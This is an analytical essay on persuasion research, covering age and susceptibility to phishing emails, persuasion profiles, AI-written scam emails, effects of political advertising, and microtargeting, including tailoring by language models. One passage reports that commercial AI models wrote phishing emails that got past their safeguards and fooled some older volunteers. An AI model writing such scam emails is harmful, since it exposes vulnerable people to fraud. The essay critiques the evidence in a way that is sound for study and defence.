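The computer scientist Daniela Oliveira and the psychologist Natalie Ebner, at the University of Florida, ran the best-known experiment on age and influence principles. They recruited 158 people for what they described as a study of internet use. Each participant received one spear-phishing email (a scam email tailored somewhat to the recipient) a day for 21 days, and a browser plug-in recorded which links they opened (Oliveira, Rocha and colleagues, 2017, *Age-Related Vulnerabilities to Social-Engineering Attacks*).

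Each email used one of Cialdini's principles and dealt with one of six areas of life, such as health, money or the law. TED's *Why we fall for phishing emails* (2020), based on an interview with Oliveira, lists seven principles: authority, scarcity, reciprocity, social proof, liking, commitment (people want to be consistent) and perceptual contrast (an offer looks better beside a worse one).

The main results by age were:

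| | Aged 18–37 | Aged 62–89 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 (56% women) | 58 (43% women) |
| Clicks per 100 emails | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Trend over the three weeks | Fell | Steady |
| Principle that worked particularly well | Scarcity | Reciprocity |
| Own estimate of how likely they were to click (1 to 5) | 2.30 | 1.96 |

The click rates come from slides Oliveira showed at Swiss Cyber Storm (2017), a security conference, and the trends from the fuller analysis by Lin, Capecci and colleagues (2019), *Susceptibility to Spear-Phishing Emails*. Overall, 43% of participants clicked at least once and 12% clicked more than once.

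The two age groups differed by only 0.3 clicks per 100 emails, with a standard error of at least 0.6, so the experiment gives little evidence that older people were more susceptible in general. Older women clicked most, and the interaction between age and sex was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but there were only about 25 older women. Since they clicked more than the older group's average of 3.2%, older men must have clicked less than that, at a rate close to or below the young people's.

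Other studies don't make the result for older women much more certain. *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, a 2018 paper on phishing, reports that women are consistently more susceptible than men, but *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks*, a review, cites several later studies that found no difference between the sexes.

The trend over time also complicates the comparison. If young people clicked less as the weeks passed and older people did not, yet their averages were almost equal, young people probably clicked more than older people at the start and less at the end. A three-day version of this experiment might have found young people easier to fool. Oliveira suggests that young people learned from experience. They may have noticed that odd emails kept coming, but they can't have learned from being caught, because the links led to an innocuous page.

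### Which principle worked on which age group

If scarcity works best on the young and reciprocity on the old, scammers would gain by sending each group different emails, and trainers by teaching each group different warnings. Oliveira recommends training tailored to age. But she also told TED that authority was the most convincing appeal at all ages. If so, scammers could send everyone emails based on authority, and all age groups would first need to learn to recognize appeals to authority.

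Accounts of the experiment differ on this point. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Merrill, 2018), a set of course slides on the study, lists reciprocity and scarcity as the top two principles for older people, and scarcity and authority for younger people. *Security for Vulnerable Populations* (Oliveira, 2017) gives interim results from 83 participants, in which young users fell for few principles and older users for a variety.

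The reported tests are also hard to reconcile. For the analysis of principles, Oliveira and colleagues give a coefficient of −0.34 (p < 0.001), which they call an effect of age, but the conference slides give 0.20 (p = 0.04). An effect of age is a difference in general susceptibility, and a single coefficient can't describe how the effects of seven principles differ.

A more basic problem is the small number of clicks. The researchers sent 3,318 emails (158 × 21), and a click rate of about 3% gives roughly 100 clicks. If these were spread evenly across the seven principles, each principle would have about nine clicks from younger people and five or six from older people. A few older people who happened to want a free offer could therefore put reciprocity at the top of the list.

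We can estimate how large a difference the experiment could detect. Each person received about three emails per principle, so the older group received 174 and the younger group 300. If we measure one principle's effect against another's, with a click rate of 3% throughout, the standard error of the differential effect is:

√[2 × 0.03 × 0.97 × (1/174 + 1/300)] ≈ 0.023

The estimate therefore has to exceed about 4.5 percentage points to be significant, which is one and a half times the average click rate. Suppose older people clicked on 5% of reciprocity emails and 3% of scarcity emails, and young people did the reverse. The differential effect would be 4 points, and an experiment would need about 250 people in each age group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the effect were 1 point, the experiment would need about 3,000 in each.

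The topic of the email also mattered, with legal matters working best in both age groups. An official-looking notice about a legal problem uses authority almost by definition, and whether someone believes it may depend on whether they drive, own a house or are waiting for a letter. The researchers balanced principles across topics, but with about three emails per principle, it is hard to separate a person's response to a principle from their response to the particular stories. Because every email used a principle, the experiment can compare principles with each other but can't show how many clicks any of them added.

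*Alexa, What's a Phishing Email?*, a paper on training, summarises a study in which younger users were more susceptible to authority and scarcity, and older users to liking and reciprocity. These results partly match the earlier finding, but they may come from the same experiment. The idea that older people are especially susceptible to reciprocity is worth testing again on more people, but it is too uncertain to justify leaving the other principles out of their training.

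### What people expected of themselves

On the last day, participants read 21 other phishing emails and rated how likely they were to click on each. Older people gave lower ratings than younger ones (p = 0.035), although they had clicked on the earlier emails at least as often. Oliveira concluded that older people are more susceptible and less aware of it.

Participants' low ratings can be consistent with 43% of them clicking at least once, because the ratings concern single emails and the 43% covers three weeks of them. If everyone had a 3% chance of clicking on each email, about 47% would click at least once in 21 emails (1 − 0.97²¹ ≈ 0.47). A person can be right that any given email is unlikely to fool them and still eventually click on one.

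The comparison between the age groups is more informative because both answered the same questions. Older people's average rating was about 0.37 standard deviations lower, with no matching difference in clicks. However, people look at emails far more carefully when rating them for a researcher than when clearing their inbox, so the ratings may reflect how well they think they can spot a scam when they try.

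Oliveira also reported differences within the older group. Among people aged 62 to 74, those with better verbal fluency or more positive feelings were more aware of their vulnerability. Among those aged 75 to 89, better short-term memory and more positive feelings seemed to protect against the emails. Memory may matter more than age itself, but these results come from dividing 58 people into subgroups.

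### Whether older people are easier to fool

Ebner's group later ran a longer experiment with better evidence of general susceptibility. In *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age*, Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues (2024) sent 60 simulated emails over 30 days to 182 people aged 18 to 90. They gave each person one point for ever opening an email, one for ever clicking on a link and one for ever submitting information. Older people had higher scores (p = 0.002) after adjustment for sex, education, income, knowledge of computers and other factors.

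This experiment tested hypotheses about age, genes and cognition, using emails that drew on several influence principles. The age effect therefore shows that older people were more susceptible to a mixture of techniques, which gives no reason to send them a different kind of email. Part of the score also comes from opening an email, which people can do without believing it.

The same people took a laboratory test in which they rated 20 safe and 20 phishing emails for suspiciousness. The safe emails are needed because someone who distrusts everything will catch every scam. Older people were worse at telling the two kinds apart. But test results correlated only weakly with behaviour at home (−0.21), so skill at spotting scams on request explains about 4% of the variation in who falls for them.

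That weak relationship may help explain why the laboratory evidence on age is mixed. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues cite one study in which older people recognised phishing emails better than younger people, and another in which young adults gave more away to fake websites. They report that field experiments have consistently found older people more vulnerable, although in the 2017 experiment this was clear only for women.

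Earlier studies often had too few older people to settle whether they are more susceptible to scam emails than younger people. In a much-cited study, Sheng and colleagues found that people aged 18 to 25 were more susceptible than other age groups, and attributed much of this to differences in experience and education. *Phishing suspiciousness in older and younger adults* points out that the average age in that sample was 30.

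Which age group is more susceptible may also depend on how far the scam has progressed. *A review of organization-oriented phishing research* describes evidence that younger users are more susceptible at early stages, such as opening an email, and older users at later ones, such as visiting the fake site. It also reports that older people were more vulnerable in financial organisations and in companies from several other sectors, but not among users of technology companies that specialise in privacy. In some of these studies, the age differences may partly reflect familiarity with computers.

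Pehlivanoglu and colleagues also looked for a biological explanation. Older people with poor working memory did worse on both tasks if they carried APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. But a larger study could easily fail to find this pattern, because only 46 participants had the variant, only one of seven cognitive measures showed the pattern, and the p-values were 0.036 and 0.042.

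### Persuasion profiles

Two people of the same age may respond to different persuasion techniques. A website can choose its next message using a persuasion profile, which is a record of how one person has responded to each technique. This method requires only the person's past responses, whereas advertisers who match messages to personality must first guess a trait.

To see whether such profiles could work, Kaptein and Eckles (2012), in *Heterogeneity in the Effects of Online Persuasion*, asked 179 students to rate science-fiction novels on web pages that gave a reason for choosing each book. They analysed each student's ratings of eight books, two with a message based on authority, two with one based on scarcity, two with one based on social proof and two with a control message.

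They then compared three statistical models:

- Each principle has the same effect on everyone.
- Some people respond more than others to persuasion of any kind.
- People differ in how they respond to each particular principle.

The third model fitted best. The comparison applies the distinction between general susceptibility and differential effects to individuals instead of cohorts, and it tests that distinction more cleanly than most research on age does.

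Authority and social proof raised ratings on average, while scarcity had no clear effect. But the estimated effect of social proof was negative for 41% of the students and significantly negative for 13%. If individual effects follow a bell curve, the 41% figure implies a standard deviation between people of about four and a half times the average effect.

Kaptein and Eckles treat this variation as an upper limit, because the students rated everything in one session. A student who was tired or bored during the two authority books would look resistant to authority. In a second experiment, 70 students rated books in three sessions about a week apart, and differences in which principle worked best on each student persisted across the sessions. This experiment had no control messages, so it doesn't show that any principle consistently backfires.

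Questionnaires on personality and need for cognition explained only a small part of the variation in people's responses. Even with age, sex and personality in the model, allowing each person a separate response to each principle improved the fit. A model that fits old data well can still predict badly, so the test in *Customizing persuasive messages; the value of operative measures* (Kaptein, 2018) matters more. It compared predictions of responses that the models had not been fitted to, and measures of people's own behaviour predicted these better than questionnaire traits did.

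This is good evidence that past responses are more useful than traits for predicting someone's response. It is weaker evidence that profiles make persuasion more effective, because a profile helps a website only if the site can use it to predict which of two messages will work better on a person, which is harder than predicting the response to either one. The 2012 experiments also measured opinions of books among students with an average age of about 25.

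Profiles of this kind would be hard to build from phishing clicks. In the Florida experiment, the average person clicked 0.6 times in three weeks, and 57% never clicked. Someone who ignored all three scarcity emails and all three authority emails gave almost no evidence of which technique would work better on them. An online shop gets far more responses from each customer.

Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) note that when companies test their staff with fake phishing emails, clicking triggers training, so the employees who get trained have already proved susceptible. If an employee clicks again a few months later, the reason could be a lasting trait or a habit that the first click strengthened, and any effect of the training is mixed in with both. A record of past clicks is therefore a poor measure of a fixed weakness to phishing in general, let alone to a particular persuasion principle.

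### Emails written by AI

AI makes convincing scams cheaper to write. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) tested personalised phishing emails on 101 people. The click rate was 12% for ordinary scam emails, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully AI-written emails and 56% for AI emails that a person had helped with. Each of the four groups had only about 25 people, so the experiment could have missed a 25-point difference between the AI and the experts in either direction. The gap between ordinary scams and the other three kinds is much too large to be chance. Much of it is probably due to personalisation, which the AI tool based on information it found online about the recipients.

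Heiding and Lermen worked with Reuters journalists to test AI-written emails on older people. They recruited 108 volunteers from a large seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California, and sent each one to three emails written by commercial AI models. Twelve of the 108 clicked on a link (11%, 95% confidence interval about 6 to 18%). One of them, an 85-year-old retired physician, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the payment.

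Heiding and Lermen describe these 12 people as compromised, but a click led only to a page explaining the study, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have handed over money or a password. On the other hand, the volunteers knew they were in a study of emails and received several within a few days, which may have made them more careful than usual.

The click rate per email was 4.5% (12 of 268) for the AI-written emails, compared with 3.2% for older people in the Florida experiment, where researchers wrote the emails. The difference can't be attributed to AI, because chance could explain it and the experiments also differed in their participants, their emails and what people had been led to expect. Rates also varied between AI models, from 8 clicks in 91 emails for one to none in 40 for another, but people received different email templates, so the emails' subjects may have mattered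 more than which model wrote them.

Heiding and Lermen call for protections that reflect how vulnerable different demographic groups are. Their experiment showed that current safeguards did not stop AI models from writing emails that fool some older people. But showing that AI-written scams are a particular danger to older people requires click rates for both younger and older people, on both AI-written and human-written emails. The experiment measured only one of these four rates, for older people receiving AI-written emails. If AI writing raised click rates from 3% to 6% among younger people and from 3% to 9% among older people, researchers would need roughly 2,300 people, each receiving three emails, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two increases.

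## Political advertisements across different voters

The phishing experiments drew too few clicks to show which technique suits which audience. Researchers have much more data on American political advertising, having tested hundreds of professional campaign advertisements on hundreds of thousands of people. Most of this research suggests that different voters respond to an advertisement in much the same way, but one careful experiment found a sizeable benefit from matching advertisements to voters.

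### The claim that people move in parallel

Alexander Coppock, a political scientist at Yale University, has made the main case against expecting much from tailored political messages. In a draft of his 2023 book *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) argued that new information about a policy shifts people in different groups in the same direction and by about the same amount. An argument for immigration should raise support by a similar small amount among supporters and opponents. The groups still disagree afterwards because they started far apart. On a graph, the groups' opinions with and without the argument form two parallel lines.

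An earlier draft, *Persuasion in Parallel* (2019), separates a strong version of the claim from a weak one. The strong version is that information has exactly the same effect on everyone. Coppock concedes that this is false, since a large enough experiment could distinguish a 3-point effect among Democrats from a 5-point effect among Republicans, but he thinks such differences rarely matter politically. The weak version is that messages don't cause backlash, where a message persuades one group but pushes another the opposite way. He accepts that backlash has probably happened but regards it as an exception.

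The claim covers arguments and evidence about policies but not group cues, which moved liberals and conservatives in opposite directions in Cohen's welfare experiments.

One of Coppock's experiments, with Emily Ekins and David Kirby, tested a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat income tax of 14.5%. About 1,000 online workers took part, as did a separate sample of journalists, lawyers, political staff and other policy professionals. Without the article, Democrats and Republicans were more than a point apart on a seven-point scale among the online workers and about 2.5 points apart among the professionals. Reading it made both parties in both samples more favourable to the tax, by between half a point and a full point, so one group may have moved up to twice as much as another.

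The book covers 23 survey experiments. Some are new, on subjects such as gun control and the minimum wage. Others are earlier studies that Coppock reanalysed or repeated, on subjects including free trade, drone strikes and the Patriot Act, an American anti-terrorism law. The typical effect was about 5 percentage points, and a third to a half of that remained after ten days. None of the experiments showed backlash.

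### Fifty-nine experiments in one election

Voters may accept policy arguments more easily than advertisements about a presidential candidate, because most have already made up their minds about the candidate. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested such advertisements during the 2016 American campaign. In each of 29 weeks between March and election day, they showed each person in a new national sample of 1,000 or 2,000 either recent campaign advertisements or one for car insurance. People then rated the candidate that the advertisement promoted or attacked and said how they would vote. The 59 experiments covered 49 advertisements, some more than once, and included 34,000 people. More than half of the tests used advertisements attacking Donald Trump.

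On average, an advertisement moved ratings of the candidate in the intended direction by 0.049 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of the same size, so this effect could be zero.

These are the differences in the effect on ratings between kinds of voter and advertisement. The average effect in this analysis was 0.056 points.

| Comparison | Difference in effect | 95% confidence interval |
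|---|---|---|
| Democrats minus Republicans | 0.035 | −0.03 to 0.10 |
| Independents minus Republicans | 0.023 | −0.08 to 0.12 |
| Closely contested states minus others | about 0 | −0.07 to 0.06 |
| Outside group as sponsor minus campaign | −0.01 | −0.10 to 0.07 |
| Attack minus promotion | −0.02 | −0.11 to 0.07 |
| General election minus primary | 0.12 | −0.01 to 0.25 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and the largest plausible one is only a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Coppock and colleagues are therefore right that, at least among the groups they compared, the small average effects don't hide a group of voters whom advertisements move a lot.

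The groups may still respond differently. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that advertisements moved Democrats about twice as much as Republicans. Chance could easily explain this gap, but the confidence interval also includes differences larger than the average effect. A twofold difference would matter to a campaign deciding where to spend its money, even if both effects are small, because the same spending would have twice the effect on one group.

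The experiments also illustrate how a literature on moderators can arise from noise. Four of the 59 effects on ratings were statistically significant, and about three should be significant by chance even if no advertisement has any effect. One advertisement in early May backfired by nearly half a point, another in October gained more than half a point, and two others in October backfired. When the researchers showed the same advertisement in different weeks, it worked about equally well each time. If journals had published only the four significant effects, theorists would have looked for explanations, perhaps in the timing or the audience.

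### Why messages seldom backfire

The expectation of backlash comes mainly from the theory of motivated reasoning, which holds that people want to be right but also want to reach conclusions they like. If the second motive is strong enough, they may dismiss unwelcome evidence, think of counterarguments and end up more convinced of their original view.

In a classic 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, students who supported or opposed the death penalty read about two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Both sides reported that their views had grown stronger. But the experiment had no comparison group, because everyone read the same mixed evidence, and it relied on the students' own judgments of how much their opinions had changed.

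Andrew Guess and Coppock redesigned the original study with 682 online workers. They randomly varied the evidence people read, then asked directly for their opinions of the death penalty. Coppock reports that the original conclusion no longer held with this stronger design.

People may also seem to reject an argument when they have only come to dislike the person making it. Coppock imagines an uncle who argues at Thanksgiving dinner for a wall on the Mexican border. On a hundred-point scale, a progressive relative's support for the wall falls from 2 to 1, her support for other border security rises from 20 to 25, and her liking for the uncle falls from 90 to 8. His arguments have still brought her closer to his view on border security. Coppock attributes the small fall in her support for the wall to a group cue, because the wall now reminds her of people she disagrees with.

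Motivated reasoning needn't produce backlash. In Coppock, Mutz and colleagues (2023), *Conversation Among Critics*, the political scientist Andrew Little said that his models of motivated reasoning often predict a weaker response to information but seldom a reversed one. Someone who discounts unwelcome evidence by half still shifts their view towards it. The absence of backlash in Coppock's experiments therefore counts against the most extreme form of the theory, but a milder form could still explain why one group responds less than another.

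Reversals are comparatively easy to detect, so experiments of this size should have repeatedly found backlash of several points if it were common. I consider the rarity of such backlash among the usual demographic and political groups one of the firmer results in this field.

There are exceptions, such as the Spanish-language advertisements that put off people who spoke only English. They fit Coppock's explanation, since the choice of language tells viewers whom a candidate wants to represent. Deliberate attempts to discourage people may be another exception. A study described on the LSE Impact Blog (2025) found that finely targeted climate messages were not especially persuasive but could be effective at dissuading and polarising people. Support for climate protection fell more sharply among those who received messages deliberately mismatched to them. A campaign could use this to divide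 its opponent's supporters, even if ordinary persuasion rarely backfires.

### What campaigns found in their own tests

Campaigns increasingly test advertisements before paying to broadcast them. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed every suitable test that the company Swayable ran for American campaigns in 2018 and 2020. These comprised 146 experiments by 51 campaigns, with 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. Campaigns couldn't withhold disappointing results, so publication bias is not a concern, unlike in the research on matching messages to personality and motives.

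In each experiment, people watched either a campaign video or a public service announcement on a subject such as texting while driving, then rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to vote for a candidate. Hewitt and his colleagues converted these ratings to a hundred-point scale and separated true differences between advertisements from sampling error. The standard deviation in the last column describes only the true differences.

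| Elections | Average effect on voting intention | Standard deviation among advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, offices below president | 2.3 points | 1.5 points |
| 2020, offices below president | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 2020, president | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

The presidential average is close to the 0.7 points found in the 2016 experiments. Effects were larger in the other races, presumably because voters knew less about the candidates. The standard deviation in the 2016 experiments was about 2 points, but that estimate was very imprecise, and the far larger archive suggests that much of that variation was noise.

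Across the three sets, the standard deviation is roughly half the average effect or somewhat less, except in 2018, when it is about two thirds. Advertisements that are 50% more effective than average are therefore not unusual, but it is hard to predict which ones they will be. Student assistants coded the videos for features that academics and campaign staff consider important, including negative tone, testimonials, specific facts, appeals to anger or enthusiasm, and the kind of person speaking. Hewitt and colleagues then checked whether these features were associated with larger effects.

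Features that predicted success in 2018 didn't predict it in 2020. Only one of 39 comparisons across elections gave a consistent and significant result. "Pushier" advertisements improved a candidate's ratings more in both sets of 2020 races, but they didn't have a larger effect on votes, and the coders often disagreed about how pushy an advertisement was. Together, the main features explained at most about a third of the differences in effect in any set of elections, and sometimes none.

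In the archive, labels for techniques are poor guides to which finished advertisement will work best, so it is hard to list the techniques that work. But campaigns did not choose their techniques at random. A campaign might use frightening advertisements mostly when it is losing, or have its best producers make its testimonials, and either could hide a technique's effect. The techniques could still have real effects that depend on the candidate, the opponent and the news.

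Campaign staff can't easily judge ads by their own reactions. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, pointed out that they tend to be younger and more political than the swing voters they want to reach, and find it hard to discount their own taste.

A campaign can still test its advertisements to find the best one. In the 2020 races below the presidency, the average advertisement had an effect of 1.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points across advertisements. The best of five is typically 1.16 standard deviations above the average, so a campaign that knew which one it was would gain about 1.8 points (1.2 + 1.16 × 0.5). In practice, test results are imprecise. If each estimated effect has a standard error of 1 point, which is realistic for an archive with fewer than 1,000 people per advertisement, the one that tests best has a true effect of about 1.5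 points on average, still over 20% more than one chosen at random.

In simulations by Hewitt and colleagues, when advertisements varied this much, campaigns did best by spending 10 to 13% of their media budget on making and testing alternatives. When advertisements hardly differed, campaigns did best by spending nothing on alternatives. Richer campaigns benefited more because they could afford larger tests and then show the winning advertisement to more people. With optimal testing, they won each vote for about $50 less than small campaigns did.

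These figures depend on the assumption that effects shrink by the same proportion outside the survey, so that an advertisement twice as effective in a test is also twice as effective on television. Nobody has checked this directly for a large set of political advertisements. Several of the people who wrote the paper worked for Swayable, which sells such tests, though the academics had the right to publish whatever they found. All the advertisements supported Democrats or attacked Republicans, so Republican campaigns might find different patterns.

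The testing described so far finds one good advertisement to show to everyone. The archive has less evidence on whether different voters need different advertisements. Average effects were somewhat larger for independents than for people who identified with a party, and about the same for men and women. The gap between independents and partisans is a difference in general susceptibility, so it gives a campaign no reason to make a second advertisement.

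### An algorithm that chooses the advertisement

Ben Tappin, David Rand and their colleagues tested microtargeting, which means sending people different messages based on data about them, in a 2023 paper, *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*. According to *Study*, an article from MIT News, which is published by the university where Rand worked, they tested it on an immigration bill called the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021 and on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

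In the first phase, more than 23,000 people either received basic information about one of the policies or watched one of many video advertisements about it. The researchers assigned the videos at random, so they could estimate how much each one changed the opinions of groups such as Democrats or older people. A machine learning model used these results to predict the effect of every video on a person with given traits. To target someone new, the system looked up that person's traits and picked the video with the highest predicted effect.

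Tappin and colleagues took existing messages and used a model to learn from the data which ones suited which people, so they didn't need a theory of persuasion. If the best video for Republicans happened to use fear, the model would choose it without classifying it as an appeal to fear. Matz and colleagues, by contrast, had assumed that introverts would like quiet advertisements and then written some.

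In the second phase, researchers assigned more than 5,000 new people to one of four groups. A control group received only the basic information. People in the other three saw a video chosen by the model, a video chosen at random, or the video that had performed best across the whole population in the first phase. Gilbert + Tobin, a law firm that summarised the study, calls this last video the "single best message".

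Without targeting, a competent campaign would use its single best message, but many experiments on matching don't compare against it. Targeted videos were about 70% more effective than that message. For example, if the best message raised support for a bill by 4 points, targeting would raise it by 6.8. The 70% figure is an average over two policies, and most of the advantage came from one of them. Gilbert + Tobin gives the immigration bill as its example of where targeting worked. In a second experiment, the system chose which of several policies to send each person a message about, and the benefit was smaller.

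The 70% is also a rough estimate. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had about 1,250 people, and the difference between two groups on a yes-or-no question would have a standard error of about 2 points. Adjusting for what the researchers already knew about people would reduce the error. Still, 4 and 6.8 points in the example differ by only 2.8, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger than 70%.

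Targeting by one trait worked as well as targeting by as many as four. The researchers gave the model different combinations of traits, such as party, age, ideology and moral values. Extra traits should help if, for instance, young Republicans respond differently from both young people and Republicans in general. One likely reason they didn't help is that many traits overlap, so someone's party already reveals a good deal about their ideology and moral values. Another is that combinations of traits may matter only slightly.

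Even if traits other than party matter, their effects are hard to learn. Suppose 11,500 people each watch one of 20 videos about a policy. Each video then has 575 viewers, or about 290 from each of two parties. Adding four age groups and three types of moral values creates 24 groups, with only about 24 people per video in each. The video that looks best in a group will often do so by chance, and the model may do worse than if it had used party alone. A campaign with much more data might learn to use more traits, but it would need to recruit people and ask for their opinions. Rand notes that an online shop gets this kind of feedback automatically when customers buy something, while a campaign rarely learns how its audience voted.

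Other experiments on microtargeting have given mixed results. In *Does Microtargeting Work?*, Jacobs-Harukawa (2021) reported that targeted messages during the 2020 presidential campaign reduced the share of people intending to vote for Joe Biden by 7.1 points. This estimate is about nine times the average effect of a presidential advertisement in the Swayable archive and applies only to people with no party alignment who hadn't yet voted, so I expect a repeat of the experiment to find a much smaller effect. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) found no evidence that customising AI-written messages works better than using one generic message.

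### How both results can be true

It might seem that Tappin and colleagues must have found something that Coppock's experiments missed or ruled out. In fact, the two results are compatible. Here is an invented example with two advertisements and two equally large parties:

| Effect on support | Advertisement A | Advertisement B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | +5 points | +1 point | +3 points |
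| Republicans | +1 point | +5 points | +3 points |

Every effect is positive, so there is no backlash. Democrats and Republicans respond equally on average, so a study that pools the advertisements would find no difference between the parties. The advertisements also work equally well on average, so a campaign gains 3 points by showing either one to everybody. But a campaign that shows A to Democrats and B to Republicans gains 5 points, or 67% more.

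Coppock's claim is mainly about the direction of effects and about averages like those in the last column, but a persuader who wants to match messages to audiences needs the values in the middle cells. The 59 experiments from 2016 mixed advertisements that used different techniques, and each weekly sample was far too small to show which advertisement worked best on which party. Their finding that Democrats and Republicans respond similarly in general leaves open whether Democrats respond more to one technique and Republicans to another.

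We can use the archive to estimate roughly how much a campaign could gain by matching candidate advertisements to voters. Suppose a campaign has 20 advertisements and two equally large groups of voters, and an advertisement's effect on one group is unrelated to its effect on the other. Based on averages for the 2020 presidential race, the best single advertisement would gain about 1.36 points, and showing each group the advertisement that works best on it would gain about 1.59, or 17% more. If advertisements that work well on one group tend to work well on the other (a correlation of 0.5), matching would gain only about 6% more. Imperfect tests would reduce both figures.

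A gain of 70% from the same numbers would require the best advertisements for one group to be among the worst for the other. That seems unlikely for advertisements attacking a well-known candidate, because most voters who dislike him probably have overlapping reasons. It is more plausible for immigration, where one video might stress border security and another fairness to families. I suspect this is why targeting helped more on one policy than the other, though two policies are too few to test the idea.

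*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) similarly criticizes research on digital platforms for focusing on average effects and neglecting differences among the groups that campaigns target. It cites a large field experiment in which a social media campaign had no effect on average but affected some subgroups differently from others. Such differences could be real, for the reasons in the table, but searching through many subgroups can also produce them by chance. A campaign would therefore do well to test its chosen matches on new people, as Tappin and colleagues did, before relying on them.

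### What survey experiments leave out

In 2023 Coppock invited five political scientists to discuss his book in writing and did not take part. The book and the experiments answer some of their points.

Several comments on the book concerned how surveys differ from ordinary life. John Sides of Vanderbilt University noted that survey experiments force people to consume information, whereas polls of the general public often show Democrats and Republicans moving apart. Eunji Kim of Columbia University added that most political messages contain the group cues that the book sets aside. If so, persuasion in parallel may apply to a kind of message that voters seldom encounter.

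According to Little, the polls and the experiments needn't conflict. If Democrats and Republicans watch different news, they can respond to information in the same way and still move further apart in their opinions. Coppock likewise attributes the gap between groups largely to group cues and to the different information they receive. This explanation defends his account of how people respond, but it limits what a campaign can conclude from that account, because people outside a survey partly choose which messages they see. The experiment by Tappin, Berinsky and Rand supports his account more directly, because arguments kept their effect even when a party leader's cue opposed them.

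Diana Mutz of the University of Pennsylvania complained that researchers rarely check whether participants took in the message. The 2016 advertising experiments did check whether participants remembered seeing a campaign advertisement, and 92 to 95% of those shown one did, compared with 2 to 4% of the control group. These answers don't show whether participants believed the information, which Mutz was also asking about.

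The critics also questioned the book's choice of issues. One of them, Little, suspected that most were issues on which more information may not produce agreement, because people differ in their values as well as their beliefs. The book covers a wide range of policies, so the pattern doesn't depend on one or two unusual ones. But Tappin and colleagues tested just two policies and found that the benefit of targeting differed greatly between them, so the choice of issue could strongly affect how well matching works even if it has little effect on the direction of persuasion.

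Sides asked whether persuasion is still parallel when both parties move the same way but one moves two or three times as far. Coppock answered that equal changes in underlying opinion can look unequal in a survey. If a message shifts everyone's underlying support by a fifth of a standard deviation, agreement rises from 50 to about 58% in an evenly split group, but only from 90 to about 93% in a group where nearly everyone already agrees. The reply is correct, but it makes the claim of parallel persuasion harder to test, because a researcher could use it to explain away many real differences. It also matters little to a campaign counting votes, which would prefer a gain of 8 points to one of 3 even if the underlying shifts were equal.

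Druckman, another of the five, renewed his objection about general messages and added that the book doesn't examine people's motivation and ability to think about a message. Averages could also hide opposite effects on people who differ in an unmeasured trait, such as anxiety or strength of group identification. Suppose a frightening advertisement raises support by 4 points among calm people and lowers it by 2 among anxious ones. If half of each party is anxious, average support will rise by 1 point among both Democrats and Republicans, and the experiment will appear to show persuasion in parallel.

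Coppock can fairly cite the many experiments that found no reversal. A trait that often caused reversals would probably produce some difference in how the groups that surveys do record respond to ads, since anxiety, for example, is more common among women than men. That difference might be small, however, and the experiments can't rule out a moderator they didn't measure.

Campaigns could start to settle this by adding a few questions about anxiety and identification to the tests they already run. By the arithmetic at the start, detecting a 2-point difference in effect between groups takes about 76,000 people, far fewer than the Swayable archive contains. But the average advertisement in the 2020 races below the presidency moved people by only 1.2 points, so a 2-point difference would come close to meaning that an advertisement had opposite effects on the two groups. Detecting a difference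 of 0.6 points, half the average effect, would take about 840,000 people if researchers used yes-or-no answers and adjusted for nothing else. That may be more people than all the campaigns in the archive tested in two elections.

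## Messages that AI tailors to the individual

Tappin and colleagues could only choose among existing videos. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can use a few facts about a recipient to write a new message for that person in seconds and at almost no cost, then do the same for everyone else on a mailing list. Paying people to do this would quickly exhaust a campaign's budget. Human writers might also do it poorly, since few of the liberals in Feinberg and Willer's study used conservative values even when trying to persuade conservatives.

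AI made tailored messages cheap to produce, which revived an old worry about microtargeting. But tailoring is worthwhile only if it persuades people better than one good message for everybody, which the same model can also write.

### The same writer with and without the data

The cleanest experiments on tailoring have one model write messages with and without information about the recipient, and decide at random who gets which. Comparing tailored AI messages with a leaflet by volunteers doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring, because the AI may also write better than the volunteers. Suppose the volunteers' leaflet raises support by 4 points and the tailored messages raise it by 7. If a general leaflet by the same AI raises support by 6.5 points, tailoring accounts for only half a point of the three-point gain.

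Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested tailored messages written by GPT-4, then the most powerful model open to the public. The 8,587 participants first answered questions about their demographics and politics. Some then read a message that GPT-4 had just written for a person with their traits, while others read an untailored message or one written for somebody with different traits. The table shows by how many percentage points each kind of message raised support for its position, compared with a control group.

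| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Untailored | Tailored to the wrong traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

On average, the tailored messages did slightly worse than the untailored ones, but the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.226). The 95% confidence interval, calculated from that P-value, is about −3.6 to 0.9 points. Tailoring may have made the messages noticeably less persuasive, and if it helped, it probably helped by less than a point.

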